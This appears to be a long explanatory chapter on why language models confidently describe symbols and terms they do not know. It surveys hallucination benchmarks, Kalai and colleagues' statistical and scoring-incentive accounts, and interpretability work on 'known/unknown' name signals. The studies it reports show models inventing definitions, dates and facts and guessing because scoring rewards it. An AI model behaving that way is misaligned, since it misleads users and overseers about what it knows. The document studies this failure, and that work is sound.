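One missing emoji can show that models sometimes treat a nonexistent symbol as real, but not how often. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests this with 62,411 invented terms and names. Invented terms also make grading easier. Grading a model's description of a molecule requires a correct description to compare it with. An invented term has no correct description, so Jung and Gonen count any confident description as a hallucination.

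### Building "entermolecule chemistry"

Jung and Gonen started from real terms in medicine, science and law, such as "nuclear chemistry", and from real names of events, places and creative works. Their program replaces half of the words in a term, so it replaces one word in "nuclear chemistry". The new word can come from another real term or be a blend of two words.

The program made "entermolecule" by removing the ending "-ic" from "enteric" (relating to the intestines) and the prefix "macro-" from "macromolecule", then joining what was left. Cutting at common prefixes and endings makes the blend look like a technical word. Replacing "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" with the blend gives "entermolecule chemistry".

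The program creates names a little differently, by attaching a specific phrase to a pattern that many real names share. For example, it combines "Methods in", from conference titles, with "Intelligent Human" to make "Methods in Intelligent Human", and "Battle for" with "Wagner" to make "Battle for Wagner".

The program then searches for each candidate in Dolma, a collection of 3.4 billion documents that includes web pages, books and academic papers. It tries four ways of capitalising the candidate and discards it if any of them has even one exact match. Recombining words at random produced real terms quite often, with 31,001 of the 109,573 candidates (28%) appearing in Dolma. After Jung and Gonen also removed some of the names that shared a pattern, 36,901 terms and 25,510 names remained.

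Each model then answers four kinds of question about a term, such as:

- Existence: "Does the term 'entermolecule chemistry' actually exist?"
- Meaning: "What does 'entermolecule chemistry' mean?"
- Date: "When did 'entermolecule chemistry' first emerge?"
- Place: "Where was 'entermolecule chemistry' discovered?"

A model hallucinates if it answers the second question with "Entermolecule chemistry is the study of large molecules in the gut". It abstains if it writes that it doesn't recognise the term but that the term might have to do with molecules in the gut, or if it replies "Did you mean 'intermolecular'?" The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of questions on which the model does not abstain.

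Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, decides whether each reply is an abstention. Four people judged a sample of 120 replies, and Gemini agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

### Explaining a term and doubting it

Jung and Gonen tested six small open models on the full set. On average, the models hallucinated on 33.4% of questions about meaning and 16.2% of questions about existence. Gemma 3 12B raises both averages a lot, with rates of 86.7% and 46.5%. The other five average 22.8% and 10.2%, so they too hallucinated about twice as often when asked for a meaning.

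These averages weight the 17 source categories equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as 28,347 invented medical terms. But the gap is no smaller for the medical terms alone, where the six models average 37.1% for meaning and 16.2% for existence.

Other models answered questions about a subset of 1,060 terms. The figures are hallucination rates in percent.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
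|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.9 | 9.1 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.3 | 33.2 | 12.5 | 16.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5 | 40.5 | 22.3 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |

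Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the table, explained 441 of the 1,060 terms but accepted only 67 as real when asked directly. Even if all 67 were among the 441, that leaves 374 terms (35% of the total) that it explained but did not accept as real. Ignorance can't be the whole reason for those false descriptions, because the model expressed doubt about the terms when asked whether they existed but not when asked what they meant.

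Jung and Gonen suggest that models are more likely to make something up when the question assumes the term exists. This can't be the full explanation, because questions about dates also assume this. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 14.3% of the terms as real but gave a date for only 0.9%. Jung and Gonen also suggest that models invent fewer dates because a date has to be specific, while a question about meaning allows many plausible answers. A low rate for dates doesn't always mean that the model doubted the term, however, because Jung and Gonen also count it as abstention when a model replies that the concept has no particular date of origin.

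The gap matters for symbol-to-language conversion because a conversion prompt is a question about meaning. "Provide a textual description of the emoji", one of Wang and colleagues' prompts, is worded as if the model knows the emoji. That assumption is safe for a row of digits, which the model can read directly. For an emoji released last month, or a hospital's in-house abbreviation, PhantomBench suggests this is a bad way to ask. Nobody has tested whether first asking if the symbol exists would prevent the false descriptions, and for Gemma 3 12B that check would miss many of them.

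Models also hallucinated more often on invented terms that closely resembled the real term they came from, and on those to which a language model assigned higher probability. Both correlations were weak, at about 0.2, but had the same direction in all seven models that Jung and Gonen analysed. This failure differs from the one with under-trained tokens, which a model may be unable even to repeat. Every piece of an invented term is familiar, so a convincing description is easy to write.

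### Size, reasoning and specialist training

In the Qwen 3 family, larger models hallucinated less only up to a point, even though a larger model should know more real terms and so be better at noticing a false one. The hallucination rate for meanings of terms fell from 22.8% with 1.7 billion parameters to 8.0% with 14 billion, but rose to 13.7% with 32 billion. For questions about where a named event or place was, the rate rose from 16.1% to 43.1% between the two largest models.

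Llama shows the split between doubting and explaining even more clearly. The 70-billion-parameter model was better than the 8-billion one at recognising that a term might not exist, with an error rate of 10.9% compared with 14.3%. But when asked what such terms meant, it explained 50.9% of them, compared with 26.4% for the smaller model. The two models come from different releases (3.3 and 3.1), so size may not be the cause.

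Jung and Gonen also found high rates in models that reason before answering. DeepSeek-R1 32B and GPT-OSS 20B were good at questioning whether a term existed, but they explained more than half of the terms, at least when the effort setting was low. The test didn't include a non-reasoning version of either model, so comparing them with other models doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

GPT-OSS does allow a comparison between levels of reasoning effort. Moving from low to medium effort cut its hallucination rate for the meanings of terms from 54.8% to 41.0%. These figures cover only finished replies, and at medium effort the model often ran out of space while still reasoning. It finished 80% of the replies about meaning. Even if every unfinished reply had ended in a hallucination, the rate would have been about 52.5%, still slightly below the rate at low effort. The apparent improvement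 for places, from 72.7% to 43.9%, is much less certain because the model finished only a quarter of those replies. At high effort it finished so few that Jung and Gonen report no rates.

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests whole questions that make no sense, rather than single terms. Its 100 questions use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics, and some rely on a plausible but nonexistent framework. Three language models grade whether a reply clearly rejects the question, partly rejects it or accepts it. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports clear rejection rates from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top and GPT-5.4 at 48%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it lowered the score. Arena suggests that training for reasoning teaches models to put more effort into answering the question, not into checking it. GPT-5.5's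 chat version, which Gostev added to the project's page (petergpt's *BullshitBench v2*) in May 2026, clearly rejected 34 questions, partly rejected 39 and accepted 27. Ashita Orbis, in a critique also titled *BullshitBench v2*, objects that the score mixes the ability to spot nonsense with a style of reply, because it heavily rewards a clear refusal. PhantomBench is more lenient and would probably count many of the partial rejections as abstentions.

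Specialist training had mixed effects in PhantomBench. Jung and Gonen tested medical and legal models on invented terms from their own fields, alongside the general models they were built from. The figures are average hallucination rates across the four kinds of question.

| Field | General model | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B: 90.1% | MedGemma 4B: 47.2% |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B: 66.8% | BioMistral 7B: 76.0% |
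| Law | Mistral 7B: 63.8% | SaulLM 7B: 89.7% |

MedGemma hallucinated about half as often as the model it came from, but still did so on nearly half of the questions. The two specialist models built on Mistral did worse than Mistral. Perhaps their training taught them the style of medical and legal writing but not which terms doctors and lawyers use. Jung and Gonen didn't test this.

### Why invented terms matter for real ones

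Few people will ask about invented terms such as entermolecule chemistry, so the benchmark is useful mainly if models treat these terms like real terms they barely know. To test this, Jung and Gonen collected rare terms and names, with at most 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, with at least 500. They compared how often eight models abstained on rare and common ones, separately for each question type and for terms and names, which gave 64 pairs of rates.

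Abstention on invented items had a correlation of 0.777 with abstention on rare real items, but only 0.306 with abstention on common ones. Squared, these correlations mean that the rate for invented items accounts for about 60% of the variation in the rate for rare items and about 9% for common ones. A general habit of abstaining would have raised both correlations, so it can't easily explain the difference.

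The models also abstained in similar ways for invented and rare items. Jung and Gonen sorted the abstaining replies into five types, such as admitting ignorance, suggesting a different term or asking for context. For a typical model, 9% of the replies about invented items would have to change type to match the mix for rare items, compared with 43% to match the mix for common items.

This supports the suspicion that a model often can't tell a term nobody uses from one it barely learned. But the correlation covers only whether the model answered, not whether it was correct, so it doesn't show that models describe rare real terms falsely as often as invented ones. A model could confidently describe hospital abbreviations about as often as invented ones, and an unknown share of its descriptions of the real ones could be right.

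### Is a guess a hallucination?

Another invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a sensible reader would guess that the term means skin inflammation caused by levamisole. It seems harsh to call that guess a hallucination just because the exact phrase isn't in Dolma.

Jung and Gonen allow a model to guess if it presents the guess as one. Breaking a term into its parts and suggesting what they could mean is one of their five types of abstention, and only a flat statement counts as a hallucination. This rule is reasonable when the reader is a person who might otherwise look for a diagnosis that doesn't exist, but it makes the hallucination rate a poor measure of how misleading the descriptions are. For example, the description "skin inflammation caused by levamisole" might not cause any errors in a later step.

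Their results by category suggest that such guesses make up part of the total. On average, the six core models explained 22% of invented names like "Clutterine" and "Convulorrhea", whose parts give few clues to a meaning, and 47% of invented diseases like "hemophilia lymphoma", which combine familiar words. All six models had a higher rate for the diseases. Still, haemophilia is a bleeding disorder and lymphoma is a cancer, so a confident account of "hemophilia lymphoma" is much harder to defend than one of levamisole dermatitis.

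Some of the terms may also exist, because Dolma doesn't contain every document and its text ends in 2023. Jung and Gonen checked 2,260 terms and names with a web search, which flagged 104 as real. In a separate check, they found close variants of 156, such as "vibration coefficients" for the invented "vibratory coefficients". Leaving out either group changed each hallucination rate by at most 1.7 points.

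In other cases a model corrects the term without saying so. Asked about a "constantflow element", it may explain a "constant flow element", which is arguably right. Jung and Gonen estimate that counting all such replies as abstentions would lower the overall rate by at most 0.45 points. A model may also switch to a different concept, such as from "deathinducing excitation" to "death-inducing signaling complex". The description may then be true of the new concept but not of the term in the question, and a user could easily miss the switch.

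A bigger problem is that a model could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B had the lowest hallucination rates of the core models, but they also abstained more often than the others on common, real items. Jung and Gonen accept that general caution may explain part of these models' good scores. Most of the models still abstained much more on invented items than on common ones. Abstaining on a common term isn't always a mistake, since many real concepts have no clear date or place of origin.

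The rates can also be too low, because an abstaining reply may contain other false statements. Jung and Gonen read 64 abstaining replies and found 23 that made specific claims about related things. Eleven of these, or 17.2% of the 64, contained something false. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be from about 10% to 28%.

For example, Mistral 7B replied that the "Delta Air train crash", an invented accident, was not a widely known aviation incident. It then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles airport on November 1, 2017, which Jung and Gonen mark as hallucinated. The benchmark still counts the reply as a success because the first statement counts as abstention, but a program that used the reply as a description would pass on a false accident with an exact date.

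Web search may solve much of the problem for ordinary users. Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots often abstain after a search finds nothing. But they point out that even when search is available, a search for a rare term may return a few results with little useful information, and searches may work less well in other languages.

### New words with a real meaning

A new word can be as unfamiliar to a model as an invented one, but the new word has a correct meaning, so abstaining is less helpful. *KoNeoBench* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,785 words and phrases that entered Korean news between 2020 and 2024. Software first identified over 1.6 million candidates, most of them fragments and misspellings. Experts kept 1,269 of these and added 516 that the software had missed.

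Many of the words are blends, which makes them easy to misread. "Danmato" combines the Korean for "sweet" with "tomato". Another word combines "hell" with "Kosdaq", a Korean stock market. When GPT-5.4 was asked which words formed this blend, it answered "health" and "doctor". The Korean spelling allows this reading, but a description based on it would be about medicine instead of shares.

In the main test of description, models wrote a dictionary definition of each word, either from the word alone or with a sentence that used it. Gemini compared each definition with the experts' and gave it up to ten points. Some of the average scores were:

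| Model | Word alone | With an example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.49 | 8.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.15 | 8.47 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 6.07 | 7.53 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 5.58 | 7.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.19 | 6.31 |
| Solar 10.7B | 3.50 | 4.41 |
| Average of all nine models | 5.93 | 7.18 |

These scores make the definitions look more accurate than they are. Only four of the ten points depend directly on whether a definition has the right meaning and key words. Two are for expressing the right attitude, such as mockery or praise, and a neutral definition of a neutral word gets both. Three are for style and one is for factuality. A model that defined danmato, in good dictionary style, as a kind of parking permit could score five out of ten, with two points for attitude and three for style, even though the definition is completely false.

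The factuality point is the part of the score that comes closest to measuring hallucination. A definition loses it for made-up content, unsupported details or excessive generalisation. All nine models did better on factuality when they had an example sentence. But when a lexicographer marked 250 of GPT-5.4's definitions by the same rules, Gemini's marks were higher than the lexicographer's, especially on factuality and style. Their total scores correlated at 0.708, so Gemini's marks are better for comparing models than for estimating how many definitions are true.

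KoNeoBench also gave models no way to get credit for admitting that they didn't know a word. Its prompt asked for a direct and assertive definition and required a fixed format with no option to abstain. It also told the model not to add unsupported details, which is hard to obey for a word the model has never seen. KoNeoBench therefore measures the quality of the descriptions a model has to give, whereas PhantomBench measures whether a model gives a description at all.

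In KoNeoBench, one sentence of context raised the average score by 1.25 points. This matters for how people use symbol-to-language conversion, because Wang and colleagues' method sends the symbol to the model without the question it came from. KoNeoBench scores also fell more steeply for words from later years when the models had no example sentence. Most of the models came out after many of the words appeared, so Lee and colleagues think the words' rarity is part of the problem, along with each model's training cutoff.

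People found these words hard too. Lee and colleagues tested 20 native speakers, half of them linguistics students, on samples of 50 words. They didn't ask people to write definitions, so there is no human score to compare with the table above. The figures here are for the other tasks, and all are percentages except the F1 score for finding the source words.

| Task | Linguistics students | Other speakers | GPT-5.4 |
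|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the word that fits a sentence | 75.0 | 62.6 | 60.0 |
| Find the source words | 63.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 |
| Find the odd one out by general meaning | 68.4 | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Find the odd one out by specialist field | 76.2 | 74.6 | 82.0 |

GPT-5.4 did about as well as ordinary speakers on the first two tasks and clearly better on the last. The linguistics students beat it on the first two, where knowing how Korean forms words probably helps most. A low score on a new word therefore doesn't show that a model understands less than people do. Whether the model admits to not knowing the word matters more here, but KoNeoBench doesn't test this in models or people.

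### Idioms that only sound real

An idiom is made of ordinary words, but speakers have to learn its meaning as a whole. In *FFE-HALLU*, Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) made 200 fake Persian idioms and proverbs. Some change a single word of a real one, such as "moon" to "sun" in "The moon won't stay behind the clouds". Others reverse the meaning, so that a foolish friend is better than a wise enemy. GPT-4o helped write the rest, and native speakers checked that none were in use.

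Each model answered two versions of the existence question: whether the idiom was fake and whether it was real. The hallucination rate is the share of fake idioms that the model accepted as real.

| Model | "Is it fake?" | "Is it real?" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.5% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.0% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.0% | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.5% | 45.0% |
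| Gemma 3 27B | 94.5% | 72.0% |

The two questions ask for the same information, so a model that knew the idioms would do equally well on both. A model that always answered "no" would accept every fake idiom under the first question and none under the second. DeepSeek-V3 comes fairly close to this pattern, which suggests that much of its success on the second question came from favoring "no". All the idioms in this test were fake, so the results don't show how many real ones the models would have rejected. PhantomBench's low rates for existence could partly reflect a similar preference, since "no" is usually the safe answer to "Does this term exist?"

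Hosseini and colleagues also reversed the task by giving models a meaning and asking for the idiom, as with the seahorse emoji. For "someone who considers themselves superior to others", one model offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian idiom. In a third test, models had to find a Persian equivalent for an English idiom. The figures show the share of replies that were invented idioms or literal phrases. They exclude real idioms with the wrong meaning, which counted as a separate kind of error.

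| Model | From a meaning | From an English idiom |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.5% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 94.0% |

A word-for-word translation of an English idiom counts as a hallucination here because the prompt asked for an existing Persian idiom. Such a translation may still be understandable, so the right-hand column includes some replies that would do little harm.

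Recognizing fake idioms and avoiding inventing them were quite separate skills. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted many of the researchers' fake idioms but invented the fewest when asked to supply an idiom for a meaning. Qwen3-235B was among the better models at rejecting fakes, yet nearly all of its translations were literal or invented. These models all have newer successors, and Persian idioms are a hard case. But the results are a reason for caution about asking a model to check its own descriptions, since a model that rejects someone else's inventions may still produce many of its own.

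## Why models explain what they do not know

Language models often write a false description of a symbol they have never seen instead of replying "I don't know". Researchers have proposed explanations based on how models learn from text, how developers score them, and a signal inside the network that marks familiar names. These explanations could all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which symbols a model will describe falsely.

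### Errors from learning text

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn the resulting base model into a useful assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

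Their argument compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones of the kind found in the training text and half are false ones picked at random. The model has to sort them. A model that writes only true statements must in effect be able to reject the false ones, so writing is at least as hard as sorting. The main inequality makes this precise:

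err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes a false statement.
- err_iiv is the share of the sorting test that the model gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid"). The model counts a statement as true if it would write that statement with a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| is the number of plausible statements that are true, and |E| is the number that are false.
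- δ compares the model with real text. It is the difference between how often the model writes the statements it counts as true and how often real text contains them.

Suppose there are ten new emoji, each with one correct description and ten plausible wrong ones. That makes 10 true statements and 100 false ones, so |V|/|E| is 0.1 and the cutoff 1/|E| is 1%. Each emoji accounts for 10% of the descriptions in real text. The model has learned what six of the emoji mean, and it writes the correct description of each 10% of the time. It has also learned that people describe the other four, but not what they mean, so it spreads the remaining 40% evenly over their 44 possible descriptions, or about 0.9% each.

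In the sorting test, the model accepts the six descriptions it has learned and rejects everything else, including the four true ones it never learned. True descriptions make up half the test and the model gets 40% of them wrong, so err_iiv is 0.2. It writes the six accepted descriptions as often as real text does, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives err ≥ 0.4 − 0.1 − 0 = 0.3, so at least 30% of the descriptions the model writes are false. The actual figure is 40% × 40/44 ≈ 36%, because 40 of the 44 descriptions the model guesses among are false.

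The model could avoid all errors by describing only the six emoji it knows, but pretraining discourages this. A model that did this would write those six descriptions 100% of the time, compared with 60% in real text, so δ would be 0.4 and the inequality would no longer require any errors. However, it would give the other four true descriptions a probability of zero, and pretraining heavily penalises low probabilities for text that really occurs. Kalai and colleagues show that whenever δ is not zero, the model could improve its pretraining score by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so pretraining tends to keep δ small.

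For this reason, they reject the common claim that all language models must hallucinate. A program that answers from a fixed list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates.

### Facts that appear only once

The meaning of an emoji is a convention, so, like a person's birthday, it can't be inferred from patterns in other facts. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound based on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

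The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once, is used to estimate how much the model has not seen, by a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts in a sample appear only once, the sample has probably missed many others. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a model gets the once-seen facts wrong, although a model may well learn them badly.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

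err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. With a singleton rate of 20%, a million training examples and δ at zero, the lower bound on the error rate is only 7.7%. With 100 million examples it rises to 18%, so the singleton rate alone is a good approximation of the bound only for very large training sets.

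On this account, models should do well on common emoji and badly on a hospital's in-house abbreviations. Digits and molecules are different because their descriptions follow rules. Kalai and colleagues attribute failures on such tasks to a poor model rather than missing facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it answered two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and correctly counted one. One obstacle is that the models receive the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Reasoning can overcome an obstacle like that, but it can't supply a missing fact, such as what an in-house abbreviation means.

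### Objections to the statistical account

The second bound assumes that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the other answers. This assumption fails for invented terms like "entermolecule chemistry", which have no correct description. It also fails for many new words, because their parts give clues to their meaning, as with the Korean blend of "sweet" and "tomato".

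An earlier version of the theory, which Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, makes even stronger assumptions. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, explain that this version has no independent notion of truth. A statement is a fact if the source of the training text could contain it, and a hallucination otherwise. The correct name of a molecule would therefore count as a hallucination if the source never mentions that molecule. The theory also assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be true. This assumption is reasonable for emoji but not for SMILES, where the rules make some unseen statements far more likely to be true than others.

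Das and Srivastava accept that the theory simplifies by leaving out prompts and treating all training text as true, but they reply that more realistic conditions could only strengthen its conclusions. Their reply seems right for false training text, but it doesn't answer the objection about rules. A model that can work out facts it hasn't seen should make fewer errors than the theory predicts.

Under its basic assumptions, Kalai and Vempala's bound gets weaker as the training text grows, which left open the possibility that enough text would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava show that within this framework, no amount of text would end hallucination as long as the model gives some probability to statements outside its training text, a tendency they call innovation. A model needs some innovation to be useful, since describing a symbol that nobody has described before requires a new statement.

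### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of describing an emoji correctly therefore averages 0.3 points by guessing and zero by abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading scale might still rank "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination.

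Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold, t, and take away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point, and abstaining earns zero. If a model's chance of being right is c, the average score for answering is:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t at 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2). At 60% confidence, answering would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and 0.9 gives a penalty of 9.

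Some earlier tests penalised wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to do the same, and to state the confidence threshold for answering in each question's instructions. If the threshold is hidden, a model that abstains often does better under some penalties, and one that guesses often does better under others. If it is stated, a single model can do best under all of them by abstaining whenever its confidence is below the threshold.

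The same idea could apply to symbol-to-language conversion. Someone checking the mood of a message might accept a description that is 60% likely to be right, but someone reading a drug abbreviation should not. Wang and colleagues' conversion prompts include no confidence threshold and no option to abstain.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is wrongly 95% confident that COC is ethanol would answer even with the confidence threshold t at 0.9. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. Inviting a model to abstain may not be enough either. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong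 dates in three attempts.

The incentive account could also explain why models doubt an invented term more readily when asked if it exists than when asked what it means. Under ordinary scoring, a model can earn a point by answering "no" to the first question, but it can only earn one on the second by giving a description. The paper supports its account with an argument about incentives and a survey of benchmarks, but doesn't test it directly by training the same model under two scoring systems and comparing the results.

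### A signal for familiar names

Some models have an internal signal for whether they recognise a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found one in Gemma 2, Google's family of open models, and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

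As a model reads a name, each layer of its network produces a row of numbers. The researchers used a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each row as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. Each pattern, called a direction, is a fixed row of numbers that appears in the sum in larger or smaller amounts. They compared how often each direction was active on known and unknown names.

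A few directions were active almost exclusively on one group, and this held for all four types of name. The clearest directions were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "unknown" direction was active on "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" (the real title is "12 Angry Men") and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". "Unknown" directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training text ended.

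To test whether these directions affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's values while it was answering:

new values = old values + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push. The researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the "unknown" direction, the model declined to answer almost every time. Adding the "known" direction made it decline slightly less often. When they altered the network so it could no longer produce the "unknown" direction, it declined much less often.

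The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the "known" direction. When they added the "unknown" direction, it wrongly declined to answer a question about a famous real player. These additions were large, about twice the size of the values the researchers added them to. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

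The "unknown" direction seems to work partly by blocking recall. Later parts of the network normally attend to a name and copy facts about it into the answer, but they attend to the name less when the direction is active.

Ferrando and colleagues found the directions using a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, yet the same directions affected refusals in the chat model. This suggests that post-training linked an existing signal to the reply "I don't know" rather than creating a new one.

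*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features, which are patterns like Ferrando and colleagues' directions, pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. These features are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known" features, which suppress the default ones and let the model answer. The invented name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines. When Anthropic's researchers interfered with this mechanism, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

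The circuit can also fail without interference. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. The researchers suggest that recognising his name suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. If so, the risk is greatest when the model recognises a subject but lacks the fact it needs.

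### From names to symbols

These findings may not carry over to symbols. The Anthropic examples are about people, and Ferrando and colleagues studied four types of name. They warn that the signal may be specific to how models recall facts. They also excluded directions that were often active on random text, so they were looking for a signal specific to named things.

If the mechanism carries over, an invented term made from familiar pieces should be riskier than one that looks completely strange. The results on invented terms fit this prediction, but only weakly. If looking like an emoji is enough to suppress the default reply, a newly released emoji could be risky for a similar reason.

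The "20 Angry Men" example suggests that the signal can be quite precise, because changing one number made a familiar title count as unknown. A comparable signal for molecules would distinguish CCO from COC. But a model could work out COC from the rules without recognising it, so the signal might make it decline a question it could answer. In a row of digits there is nothing to recognise, so a miscount probably wouldn't trigger a warning.

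Researchers could easily adapt the song-title test to emoji released after a model's training cutoff. They could check whether these emoji activate the "unknown" directions, and whether adding those directions stops the model from inventing descriptions.

Kim and colleagues compared ways of detecting confabulations, the errors that no rewording corrects. Signals from inside the network were more informative about these errors than signals from the model's written output. This indirectly supports looking inside the model, where there may be some evidence of its ignorance that doesn't show in its reply.

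### How often leading models guess

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures guessing with a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is therefore the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. The test appears to run without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so the models can't search for the answers. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum reasoning effort and the Gemini models at high effort.

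| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many false answers. Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and gets 6 of the other 10 wrong, a rate of 60%. Another answers 40 correctly and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong. Its rate is only 20%, but it has given twice as many false answers. For an unfamiliar symbol, though, the rate matters more, because it measures how often a model gives a false answer when it doesn't have the right one.

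The firm's main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones, which is the same as Kalai and colleagues' scoring with a penalty of 1. We can estimate how three of the models would score under other penalties from the published figures. The three include Claude Fable 5.1 because it had the highest accuracy in the October results.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon |
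|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 58% | 48% |
| Wrong | 22% | 4–5% | 2% |
| Partial or not attempted | 10% | 37% | 50% |
| Score, no penalty | 68 | 58 | 48 |
| Score, penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Score, penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | 2 | 44 | 42 |
| Score, penalty 9 (t = 0.9) | −130 | 17 | 29 |

Fable 5.1 is best if there is no penalty for wrong answers, Carbon if the penalty is one or three points, and Argon if it is nine. Kalai and colleagues describe this trade-off for hidden penalties. The models might have answered differently if their instructions had stated the penalty.

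Artificial Analysis (2025) also made the incentive argument when it launched the benchmark, writing that scoring without a penalty rewards models, and the companies training them, for attempting every question. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. If GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate fell from 59% to 4% with the same accuracy, its index score would rise by 2.75 points. That is a real incentive, given that only two points separated the top three models in late October, but accuracy still counts for twice as much.

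These results concern ordinary factual questions, so they don't show how often the same models would invent a meaning for an emoji or an abbreviation. They do show that better models don't always guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the overall index, but its hallucination rate was nine points higher.

### Training a model to abstain

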